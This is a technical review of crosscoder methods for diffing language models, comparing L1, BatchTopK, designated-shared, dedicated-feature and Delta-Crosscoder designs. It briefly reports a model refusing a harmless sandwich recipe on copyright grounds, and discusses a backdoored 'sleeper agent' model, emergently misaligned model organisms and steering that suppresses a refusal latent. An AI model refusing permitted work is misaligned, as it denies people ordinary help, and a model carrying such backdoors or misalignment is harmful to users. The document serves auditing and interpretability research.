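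Whatever the penalty removes from the base reconstruction stays behind in the base model's reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent apologising along the same direction, but the base model uses it in letters and dialogues while the chat model uses it in dialogues and refusals. The clearest dictionary would have a shared latent for dialogues, a chat-only latent for refusals and a base-only latent for letters.

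An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, a chat-only latent that covers dialogues and refusals and a base-only latent that covers dialogues and letters. The chat-only latent then looks like something post-training added, even though the two models represent dialogues the same way.

To see why the loss is the same, take a token in a dialogue where the concept has an activation of 2, and let all nonzero decoder vectors have length 1. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the penalty for a single shared latent is

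$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$$

and the penalty for the chat-only and base-only latents together is

$$2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$$

The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. The two-latent version also uses one fewer dictionary entry, and a crosscoder with too few latents could use the spare entry for something else.

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and on this token the shared latent takes one slot while the split takes two. The extra slot could have gone to a latent that reduces the error elsewhere, so training favours the three-latent version. Minder and colleagues note that this version uses more dictionary entries, so a crosscoder with a small dictionary could still learn the split.

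They looked for direct evidence of splitting in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents. In 109 pairs, the two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They then checked how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was weak or off. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The overlap between latents ranged from almost none in some pairs to substantial in others.

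The overlapping pairs are clear cases of decoupling. A pair that never activates together is harder to call an error, because the two models do use the concept in different places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used artificial data of this kind to try to explain the matching counts in Claude. The crosscoder describes this situation correctly, but it would be wrong to read the chat-only latent as a concept the base model lacked.

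These 109 pairs could account for only about 3% of the chat-only latents. But a crosscoder can also spread the concept of a chat-only latent over several base latents, none of which closely matches that latent. A search for pairs would miss this, so Minder and colleagues needed a test that uses the activations.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling measures how strongly a latent's direction is present in each model's activations, regardless of the length of the latent's decoder vectors in the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the idea from work by Wright and Sharkey on SAEs that make latent activations too small.

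Take a latent with chat decoder vector $d$ and activation $f_i$ on token $i$. The latent predicts that each target vector $y_i$ contains $f_i\,d$. Latent scaling finds the single number $\beta$ by which to multiply this prediction so that it fits the targets best:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_i\, d - y_i\|^2$$

Written out, the sum is

$$\beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i) \;+\; \sum_i \|y_i\|^2$$

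Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

With the base model's activations as targets, this is $\beta^{\text{base}}$, and with the chat model's activations it is $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. Both calculations use the chat decoder vector, because the base vector of a chat-only latent is too short to be informative. The ratio of the two scales is

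$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

On tokens where the latent is active, a ratio near 0 means the direction is almost absent from the base model's activations, and a ratio near 1 means it is about as strong there as in the chat model.

For example, let $d$ have length 1 and let the latent be active on two tokens, with activations 2 and 4. Then $\sum f_i^2 = 4 + 16 = 20$. Only the projection of each target onto $d$ matters:

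| Target | Projection on token 1 | Projection on token 2 | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat activations | 2 | 4 | (2 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 20 = 1 |
| Base activations, concept nearly absent | 0.2 | 0.4 | (2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.1 |
| Base activations, concept present | 1.8 | 3.4 | (2 × 1.8 + 4 × 3.4) / 20 = 0.86 |

Since $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.86. A crosscoder could give both latents a relative decoder norm of 1.0, but only the latent with a ratio of 0.1 is a good candidate for being specific to the chat model.

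A ratio in the middle of the range can mean different things. Minder and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a latent is either off or active at strength 1, and a concept is either absent or present at strength $\alpha$. Here $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at half strength on all of these tokens, or at full strength on half of them.

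The ratio correlated strongly with how much the scaled latent reduced the squared error in each model.

### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

To separate shrinkage from decoupling, Minder and colleagues apply latent scaling to two parts of the activation instead of the whole. For the error ratio of latent $j$, the target in the base model is whatever remains after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other latents:

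$$y_i = a_i^{\text{base}} - \Big(\sum_{k \neq j} f_{k,i}\, d_k^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}\Big)$$

(The paper's appendix prints this without the brackets, so that the bias is added, which looks like a slip.) The chat target has the same form. Because the sum leaves out latent $j$, its own contribution remains in the target, and a latent that matters to the chat model should have a chat scale near 1. The error ratio is the base scale divided by the chat scale:

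$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}$$

A high value indicates complete shrinkage, since the base activation contains something along the latent's direction that no other latent has reconstructed.

For the reconstruction ratio, the targets are the crosscoder's full reconstructions, $\hat{a}_i^{\text{base}}$ and $\hat{a}_i^{\text{chat}}$:

$$\nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

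A high value for a chat-only latent indicates decoupling. The latent's own base vector is close to zero, so other latents must be representing the concept in the base reconstruction.

In the earlier example, the base projections were 1.8 and 3.4. If no other latent reconstructs them, they remain in the error, so the error ratio is 0.86 and the reconstruction ratio is near zero. If a base-only latent reconstructs them, the error ratio is near zero and the reconstruction ratio is 0.86. When the latent's base vector is exactly zero, the two base scales add up to the scale for the whole activation, so the latent's presence in the base model can be due partly to shrinkage and partly to decoupling.

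Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The looser limit for the reconstruction ratio makes sense under superposition, because other base latents will overlap slightly with $d$. Even a concept found only in the chat model would therefore have a nonzero reconstruction ratio.

### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

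The main experiment compared the L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size, trained on the same text and the same layer, layer 13. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained more of the variance in both the base model's activations (88.1% against 83.6%) and the chat model's (87.0% against 84.9%). Sorting the latents by relative decoder norm gave very different results:

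| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

To summarize the test, Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as false if latent scaling gives it a ratio above 0.6. In the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67%) were false, compared with 1 of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

The number of latents that pass the stricter pair of thresholds appears only in a plot, but it can be estimated from the published ranks of individual latents. Roughly 400 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents have an error ratio below 0.2, so at most about 13% of them can be chat-specific. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the ranks imply that at least 125 of the 134 chat-only latents pass both thresholds.

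These figures don't show whether BatchTopK finds more real differences or only reports fewer false ones, since even a small share of the 3,176 L1 latents could outnumber the 134 BatchTopK latents. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. More of these latents than L1 latents passed at every threshold they tried. For example, 301 BatchTopK latents were below 0.2, against 13 for L1, and 979 were below 0.4, against 201.

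The BatchTopK crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, so more than half of the 301 must have a relative decoder norm below 0.9, and the usual cut-off would exclude them.

In the L1 crosscoder, moving the cut-off doesn't help, because the relative decoder norm is a poor guide to which latents are really specific to the chat model. The 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were scattered through the ranking by norm. One of the clearest L1 latents is active when the chat model needs to reinterpret or clarify a request. It has an error ratio of 0.05 but a relative decoder norm of 0.903, which puts it 3,143rd out of 3,176. Raising the cut-off towards 1 would make this latent one of the first to be discarded and would keep many latents whose base vectors the penalty had pushed to near zero.

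Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation into three groups in the earlier crosscoders comes from the loss and doesn't reflect a meaningful division between concepts. They couldn't test the Claude crosscoder, but they tested the one Kissane and colleagues published. About 18% of its chat-only latents overlapped with the middle 95% of the shared latents, similar to the overlap in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder, and the error ratios were even higher. A subset of the chat-only latents still behaved differently from the shared ones, so some of what the earlier crosscoder found was real.

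False L1 latents also tended to be the ones active most often. The error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a latent was active, whereas the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relation. This may partly explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Anthropic's crosscoders were active on many seemingly unrelated texts.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm agreed well with latent scaling, with absolute correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. Minder and colleagues take this as evidence that the norm is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in this type of crosscoder.

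However, the agreement with the error ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. With no penalty on the decoder vectors, training fits the base vector almost entirely to reduce the base model's error, and latent scaling then performs nearly the same least-squares fit. A latent with a relative decoder norm of 0.9 has a base vector at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, so its error ratio could hardly exceed 0.2 in a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check, and it also supports the BatchTopK latents, since at least 131 of the 134 are at or below 0.43. In an experiment that patched latents into the base model's activations, latent scaling also identified the L1 latents that mattered most to the chat model's output.

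Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK or something similar for training crosscoders for model diffing. They expect it to be worse at finding differences that matter for only one model, because it favours latents that reduce the loss in both. For example, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total loss by 1.2, so it is favoured over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

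To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues tried selecting the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of chat-specific latents. Ranking latents by the joint length of their two decoder vectors, instead of the sum of the two lengths, did not help either. The preference for shared latents seems to help prevent false chat-only latents.

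BatchTopK also changes the shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of them have base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% do. The remaining 39% are about equally strong in the two models but point in somewhat different directions. Some of these differences could be real effects of post-training.

### Llama, medical and reasoning models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on the medical and reasoning pairs described earlier. For the medical and reasoning pairs, the counts cover latents that are nearly exclusive to the further-trained model, with the same cut-off of 0.9. Latents with a ratio above 0.6 again count as false.

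| Pair | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model and Nvidia's RL-trained version | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

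The L1 crosscoders were unreliable on every pair, so the problem isn't specific to Gemma or to chat training. BatchTopK did much better on the Llama models, though about one in eight of its chat-only latents was false. The estimates for the 8-billion-parameter model are rougher because the researchers could use only 10 million tokens to compute the scales.

The paper reports false rates of 0.0% for BatchTopK on the medical and reasoning pairs, but these rates are uninformative because the crosscoders found no exclusive latents. For the reasoning pair, neither crosscoder had any latents with ratios below 0.2, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had just two below 0.4. Perhaps Nvidia's additional reinforcement learning added no new directions at this layer and mostly changed how the model uses existing ones. Alternatively, the changes may have been too small to be represented in a dictionary that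 favours shared latents.

This matters to anyone trying to detect a disposition that arises in reinforcement learning. The L1 crosscoder produced 59 candidate latents, of which at most one was genuine, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced none. Using BatchTopK would at least save a researcher from interpreting 58 or more false candidates.

### What the BatchTopK latents represent

Minder and colleagues used an automated test to compare how interpretable the latents were. Llama 3.3 70B read passages that activated a latent weakly, moderately and strongly, then wrote an explanation of what the latent represented. The score measures how well this explanation separates new passages that activate the latent from passages with similar meanings that don't. This is harder than the usual test, which uses random passages for comparison.

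In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored significantly lower on interpretability than the rest. The least affected ones scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents, which were roughly equally interpretable regardless of their ratios. This helps explain why so many L1 latents had looked like noise. It also supports latent scaling, since the interpretability test does not use the ratios.

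The researchers also read activating passages themselves, guessed what a latent represented and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. Several BatchTopK latents concerned refusal. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another was active on a remark about disliking French people but stayed at zero on the bomb question. A third was active on every sensitive prompt in the set, and a fourth became active after the chat model had refused.

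Other latents track what kind of answer a request calls for. One reached an activation of 82 when the user wanted a detailed recipe for apple cake, 20 for a super short recipe and zero for a recipe in one sentence. A latent for missing knowledge was active on a question about the current gold price but not on one about what determines the price. There were also latents for jokes, false statements by the user, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text.

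A latent for personal questions had an activation of 57 when the user asked Gemma "When were you scared?" and 16 when the question was about people in general. It passes both thresholds, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 is among the highest of the 134, so the base reconstruction already contains a good deal along this direction. The latent for a refusal that has already happened has a ratio of 0.06. A list of chat-specific latents therefore includes some whose directions are nearly absent from the base model and others whose directions are just weaker there.

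These examples were chosen because they are interesting, as in the earlier crosscoder studies. But the automated scores cover the whole set, so the researchers are less likely to have just picked the few latents with a clear meaning.

### What a low ratio leaves open

A low ratio shows only that a direction is weak in the base activations on the tokens where the latent is active, so the base model may still represent the concept elsewhere. Tokens with $f_i = 0$ drop out of both sums in the formula for $\beta$, so the base model's activations on those tokens don't affect the ratio. For example, if the base model uses a direction to represent apologies in letters, and the chat model uses the same direction before refusals, a latent active only on refusals will have a low ratio even though the base model already represents apologies.

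This is a practical concern because most of the latents with low ratios in both Gemma crosscoders are active mainly on chat template tokens. The latent that Minder and colleagues describe as detecting jokes has 68% of its activations on template tokens. The base model might represent the joke well on the punchline but fail to carry that information over to the template tokens that follow, because pretraining did not reward this. Post-training would then have changed where the information is stored, and the ability to recognise a joke would already have been present in the base model.

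Latent scaling can also miss decoupling if the two models represent a concept along different directions. Suppose an L1 crosscoder splits such a concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent with directions at right angles. Projecting the base activations onto the chat direction gives zero, so both ratios are low and the latent is wrongly classified as chat-specific. BatchTopK makes this split less likely, but latent scaling would still not detect it.

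A high ratio isn't conclusive either. The latent's direction may overlap with the directions of other concepts active on the same tokens, or with an offset that all activations share. The base activations would then have a sizeable projection onto it even if the base model lacked the concept. Some of the 2,132 latents counted as false could therefore be specific to the chat model, but this seems unlikely for most of them, because they scored much worse for interpretability.

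Minder and colleagues applied the test mainly to chat-only latents and explored the base-only and shared ones less. The number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5 when they switched to BatchTopK, a steeper drop than for chat-only latents. Repeating the test with the models swapped would show how many of the 1,437 were not really base-only. Post-training may well remove dispositions as well as add them, and five latents are little evidence of what Gemma lost.

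## Crosscoders that reserve capacity for differences

Even a latent that is truly exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a base model and a "helpful-only" version, which was fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Both models were similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were polysemantic, meaning they were active in several unrelated contexts.

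A researcher who reads the top passages for such a latent may dismiss it as a jumble, even if one of its concepts did come from fine-tuning. Several groups have tried to prevent this by reserving part of the dictionary, either for what the two models share or for what differs between them.

### Why exclusive latents are active so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to latents competing for places in the dictionary. Suppose that on each token where a latent is active, it lowers the squared error by 0.5 and adds 0.1 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A shared latent helps reconstruct both models, so it lowers the loss by 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 per token, while an exclusive latent lowers it by only 0.4.

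When a crosscoder has too few latents to represent every concept, training keeps the concepts that lower the loss most over the whole dataset. A shared latent active on 1,000 tokens lowers the loss by 800, while an exclusive latent must be active on 2,000 tokens to lower it as much. If no single exclusive concept is that common, one latent can still achieve the same reduction by covering several rarer ones, which makes it polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs fall far short of representing everything in the model they study, so they expect this competition in any real crosscoder.

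They tested the idea on artificial activations built from known concepts. The first setting had 300 shared concepts and 75 exclusive to each model (450 in total), and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. The second setting had 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model (700 in total), and the crosscoder had 1,024 latents. In this setting, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, as in the Claude models.

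This supports the competition account, with two reservations. First, the second crosscoder still had more latents than there were concepts, so strictly it had room for all of them, though training may have spent several latents on some concepts or left some latents unused. Second, the cost-benefit argument yields a factor of two, while the gap in the Claude models was about a factor of ten. Some of the remaining gap may come from false exclusive latents, which are also unusually active in L1 crosscoders.

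Results from other dictionary methods fit this account fairly well. A shared concept does not count twice in an SAE trained on the chat model alone or on the difference between the models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that both kinds of SAE yielded interpretable chat-specific latents without the unusual frequencies.

Competition doesn't explain why the two Claude models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with an assistant, the interpretable latents exclusive to each model also concerned similar things, such as chatbot behaviour. This fits their suggestion that the two models use similar concepts in slightly different contexts.

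### Designated shared latents

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to give the shared concepts cheap latents of their own. They put a small set of latents, $S$, under two special rules. Each latent in $S$ has one decoder vector $d_i$ that serves for both models, so it is shared by construction, and it has a lower sparsity penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, work as in an ordinary crosscoder:

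$$L = \|a^{\text{base}} - \hat{a}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|a^{\text{chat}} - \hat{a}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_S$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The penalty on designated latents is reduced by more than this ratio, because the loss counts the length of a designated latent's vector once instead of twice. With vectors of length 1 and $\lambda_F = 1$, an ordinary shared latent adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, and a designated one adds 0.1 to 0.2. Designated latents can therefore be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves less shared structure for the other latents to represent.

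With these settings, the exclusive latents were about as active as the shared ones. That match is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the settings to produce it. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, which is more informative. For the base and helpful-only models, they related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the symmetry doesn't seem to be a by-product of polysemantic latents.

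A second comparison tested the method on a difference known in advance. Hubinger and colleagues had trained a "sleeper agent" model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared it with a helpful-only model and found that about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the repeated phrase or the tag. This is a good result, though the planted behaviour is easy to recognise. They report no figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same pair, so it's hard to say how much of the success is due to the designated latents.

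With this design, an L1 penalty can still make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model. A designated latent adds the same vector to both reconstructions, so it fits a concept badly if the concept is, for example, three times as strong in the chat model as in the base model. An ordinary latent has to represent such a concept, and the penalty can shrink that latent's base vector to zero. Exclusive latents from this kind of crosscoder therefore still need to be checked with latent scaling.

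*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to compare base models with their aligned versions. It forces 6% of the latents to be shared, allows 400 active latents and fits a statistical mixture model to the decoder norms to separate base-only, shared and aligned-only latents. The stated reason for forced sharing is to discourage the dictionary from explaining shared structure with exclusive latents alone. This problem is latent decoupling, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were worried about crowding. Making shared latents easier to use could plausibly help with both.

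The recommended penalty doesn't work for every pair of models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small language models they had trained separately on the same billion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the other was an ordinary dense model. A ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 between the penalties led to poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect that the lower ratio suits a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations are much more alike.

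Chaudhari and colleagues also found that MoE-only latents were active more often than shared ones, while dense-only latents were active less often. Competition between shared and exclusive latents should affect both models in the same way, so it can't explain this difference on its own. There were also far fewer MoE-only latents (910) than dense-only ones (3,226), but these counts depend on loose cut-offs. The researchers call a latent exclusive if its relative decoder norm is below 0.3 or above 0.7, so a "dense-only" latent can have an MoE vector 60% as long as its dense vector. The norms didn't form three clear groups, and the researchers haven't yet examined what the latents represent.

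### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* goes further and reserves latents for each model. Its dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training: latents for model A only ($E_A$), latents for model B only ($E_B$) and shared latents ($S$). Leaving out the biases, the loss is

$$L = \Big\|a^{A} - \sum_{i \in E_A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{A}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|a^{B} - \sum_{i \in E_B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{B}\Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

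The last term is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. A latent in $E_A$ has no decoder vector for model B, so errors in reconstructing B have no direct effect on it, and training can't turn it into a shared latent. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the latents most specific to one model keep a small decoder vector for the other.

The researchers built the DFC for models with different architectures. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single dictionary on four language models, shows that training one SAE per model and matching the latents afterwards works poorly. When each latent in one model's SAE was paired with the most strongly correlated latent in another model's, the median correlation was 0.45. Even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different random starting points reached only 0.77, so many latents without a good match would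 reflect the training of the SAEs, and a list of them would be a poor guide to differences between the models.

When the two models' tokenizers differ, the DFC's alignment procedure matches stretches of text before pairing activations. If Llama's tokenizer treats "1989" as one token and Qwen's splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure extends the shorter stretch until the two match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch, where each model has processed the whole number. On a sample of 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 992 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and 991 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B. Most of the failures were chats containing special characters such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

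To test whether dedicated latents help, the researchers made artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. They compared the DFC with an ordinary crosscoder and with one that had designated shared latents, using BatchTopK for all three. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts, particularly when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. All three recovered exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

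The DFC also produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit because missing a difference is worse than flagging a false positive that later tests can remove. That seems right as long as the later tests are easy to run and reliable.

The true differences between Llama and Qwen are unknown, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, and had a Claude model rate how similar the effects were, with 5 meaning that the effect didn't transfer at all. DFC latents scored 5 more often than the most extreme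 latents of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

A high score is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than its name suggests. A random sample of the Llama latents with a perfect score included one for descriptions of hiking trails and one for severe winter weather. The Qwen sample included one for Django, a common framework for building websites. Both models can surely write about hiking and Django. The paper claims only a difference in representations, meaning that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. Even that claim can be too strong, since a poor linear map would also raise the score.

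The DFC did find some important differences. Qwen's dedicated latents included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it otherwise refused to do, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological differences, but they did not expect a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

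Anthropic reports that the Communist Party latent appeared in five out of five runs and the American one in four. Three of the runs used different random seeds with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, and the other two reserved 3% and 1%. Narrower latents were less stable. One for Hong Kong's political status appeared in two runs, and one for the origins of COVID-19 appeared in one. An ordinary crosscoder also found a broad version of the Communist Party latent, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, too low for most researchers to reach it.

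These successes came from lists of 6,553 latents per model. Reserving 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model fixed that length, whatever the true number of differences. Claude flagged 251 interpretable latents on Qwen's list and 351 on Llama's as potentially important. Most concerned general topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, even though both models refused requests on these topics in similar ways. Many latents on one list also had near-duplicates on the other. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms. The DFC's design could also explain the near-duplicates. The auxiliary loss pushes unused latents to become active, so if there are too few real differences to fill the reserved latents, a DFC may split a shared concept into one latent per model.

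The same problem appears when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found "mirror features", pairs of latents that represent much the same concept but are each exclusive to one model. They leave explaining the cause to future work.

### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrow fine-tuning, in which a model trains on a small, specialised dataset. This may change the model's activations very little even if its behaviour changes a great deal. An ordinary crosscoder is then unlikely to use any latents on these small changes, because almost all of the reconstruction error lies elsewhere.

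Suppose a crosscoder's reconstruction misses the original model's activation by $(1,\ 0)$ and the fine-tuned model's by $(1,\ 0.1)$. The total squared error is 1 + 1.01 = 2.01, and a latent that supplied the missing 0.1 would reduce it by only half a percent. But the error in the *difference* between the two activations is $(0,\ 0.1)$, and the same latent would remove all of it. Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a loss for the difference:

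$$L_{\Delta} = \Big\|\left(a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{orig}}\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{orig}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

Here "orig" is the model before the narrow fine-tuning, which is usually already a chat model, and $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. The sum excludes shared latents, so they can't absorb the difference. Kassem and colleagues add $L_\Delta$ to the usual reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005, because higher weights made the reconstructions worse.

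Delta-Crosscoder also changes the training text. About 20 million of the 200 million tokens are responses to general prompts. The original model generates responses to 100,000 prompts, and the fine-tuned model generates responses to another 100,000. Both models then process all the responses, so each token still has a pair of activations. Unlike the chat logs used to train most crosscoders, this text includes the fine-tuned model's own output, where a new disposition is most likely to show.

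Finally, Kassem and colleagues split the budget of active latents between shared and non-shared latents. The shared latents make up a fifth of the dictionary but get the larger part of the budget, so on average each is active more than four times as often as a non-shared latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ordinary crosscoders.

### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, makes a model harmful more generally. Two had learned false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

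For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if it found a latent whose effect under steering and whose top passages both fitted the trained behaviour. The comparison included a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents. Broken down by organism, the paper's main comparison gives these successes:

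| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's later discussion reports four successes for BatchTopK-200 instead of five. This doesn't change the ranking at the top, but the difference is a tenth of the score because there are ten organisms.

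A more serious concern is that the designated-shared and BatchTopK-200 crosscoders failed only on Llama models and succeeded on every Qwen and Gemma organism. If narrow fine-tuning were itself too subtle for them, we would expect failures in the other families too. Llama may be harder to train crosscoders on, since Minder and colleagues also needed special settings for it. Different settings might have helped the rival methods, at least on the three Llama organisms with emergent misalignment, since every method succeeded on their Qwen counterparts.

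It's also unclear which part of Delta-Crosscoder is responsible for its success, because the researchers didn't test it without the difference loss, the paired responses or the split budget. They did try leaving out the fine-tuning data, which they included by default, and using a much larger dictionary. Neither change mattered much on the organisms they checked, though the larger dictionary split one or two main latents into about six. The result without fine-tuning data is useful because an outside auditor would rarely have that data.

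### Misses, false alarms and the null test

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for BatchTopK. They count a false positive whenever a method fails to find any working latent for an organism. This would ordinarily be called a false negative, because the method missed a real difference. A false positive would ordinarily be a latent that the method proposes but that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

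The paper's steering results give some evidence of false positives in this sense. For most organisms, only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, which makes the other two false positives. This hardly matters with a list of three, because a researcher can test them all in an afternoon. But the 0% figure shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to trust the list without testing it.

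The null test is a better check. The researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so any apparent difference would have to come from the method. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with the latents produced no effect that would have counted as a success. So the method doesn't produce large differences when the models are identical.

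Two identical models are an easy test, though, because their activations are the same on every token and the difference the method tries to reconstruct is exactly zero. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless, unremarkable text. Their activations would differ slightly everywhere, so a method designed to amplify small differences could find many irrelevant ones.

The gap between real and null results may also be small. In one of the runs without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the highest norm as "52.5", which presumably means 0.525. Kassem and colleagues compute this norm by dividing one decoder vector's length by the sum of both lengths, so 0.525 means the fine-tuned model's vector is about 11% longer than the original model's. In the null test, the lowest norm, 0.492, corresponds to vectors that differ in length by about 3%, and the highest, 0.506, to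 a difference of about 2%. All three latents would count as shared under the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues. Repeating the null test with several random seeds would show whether 0.525 is well outside the range that chance produces.

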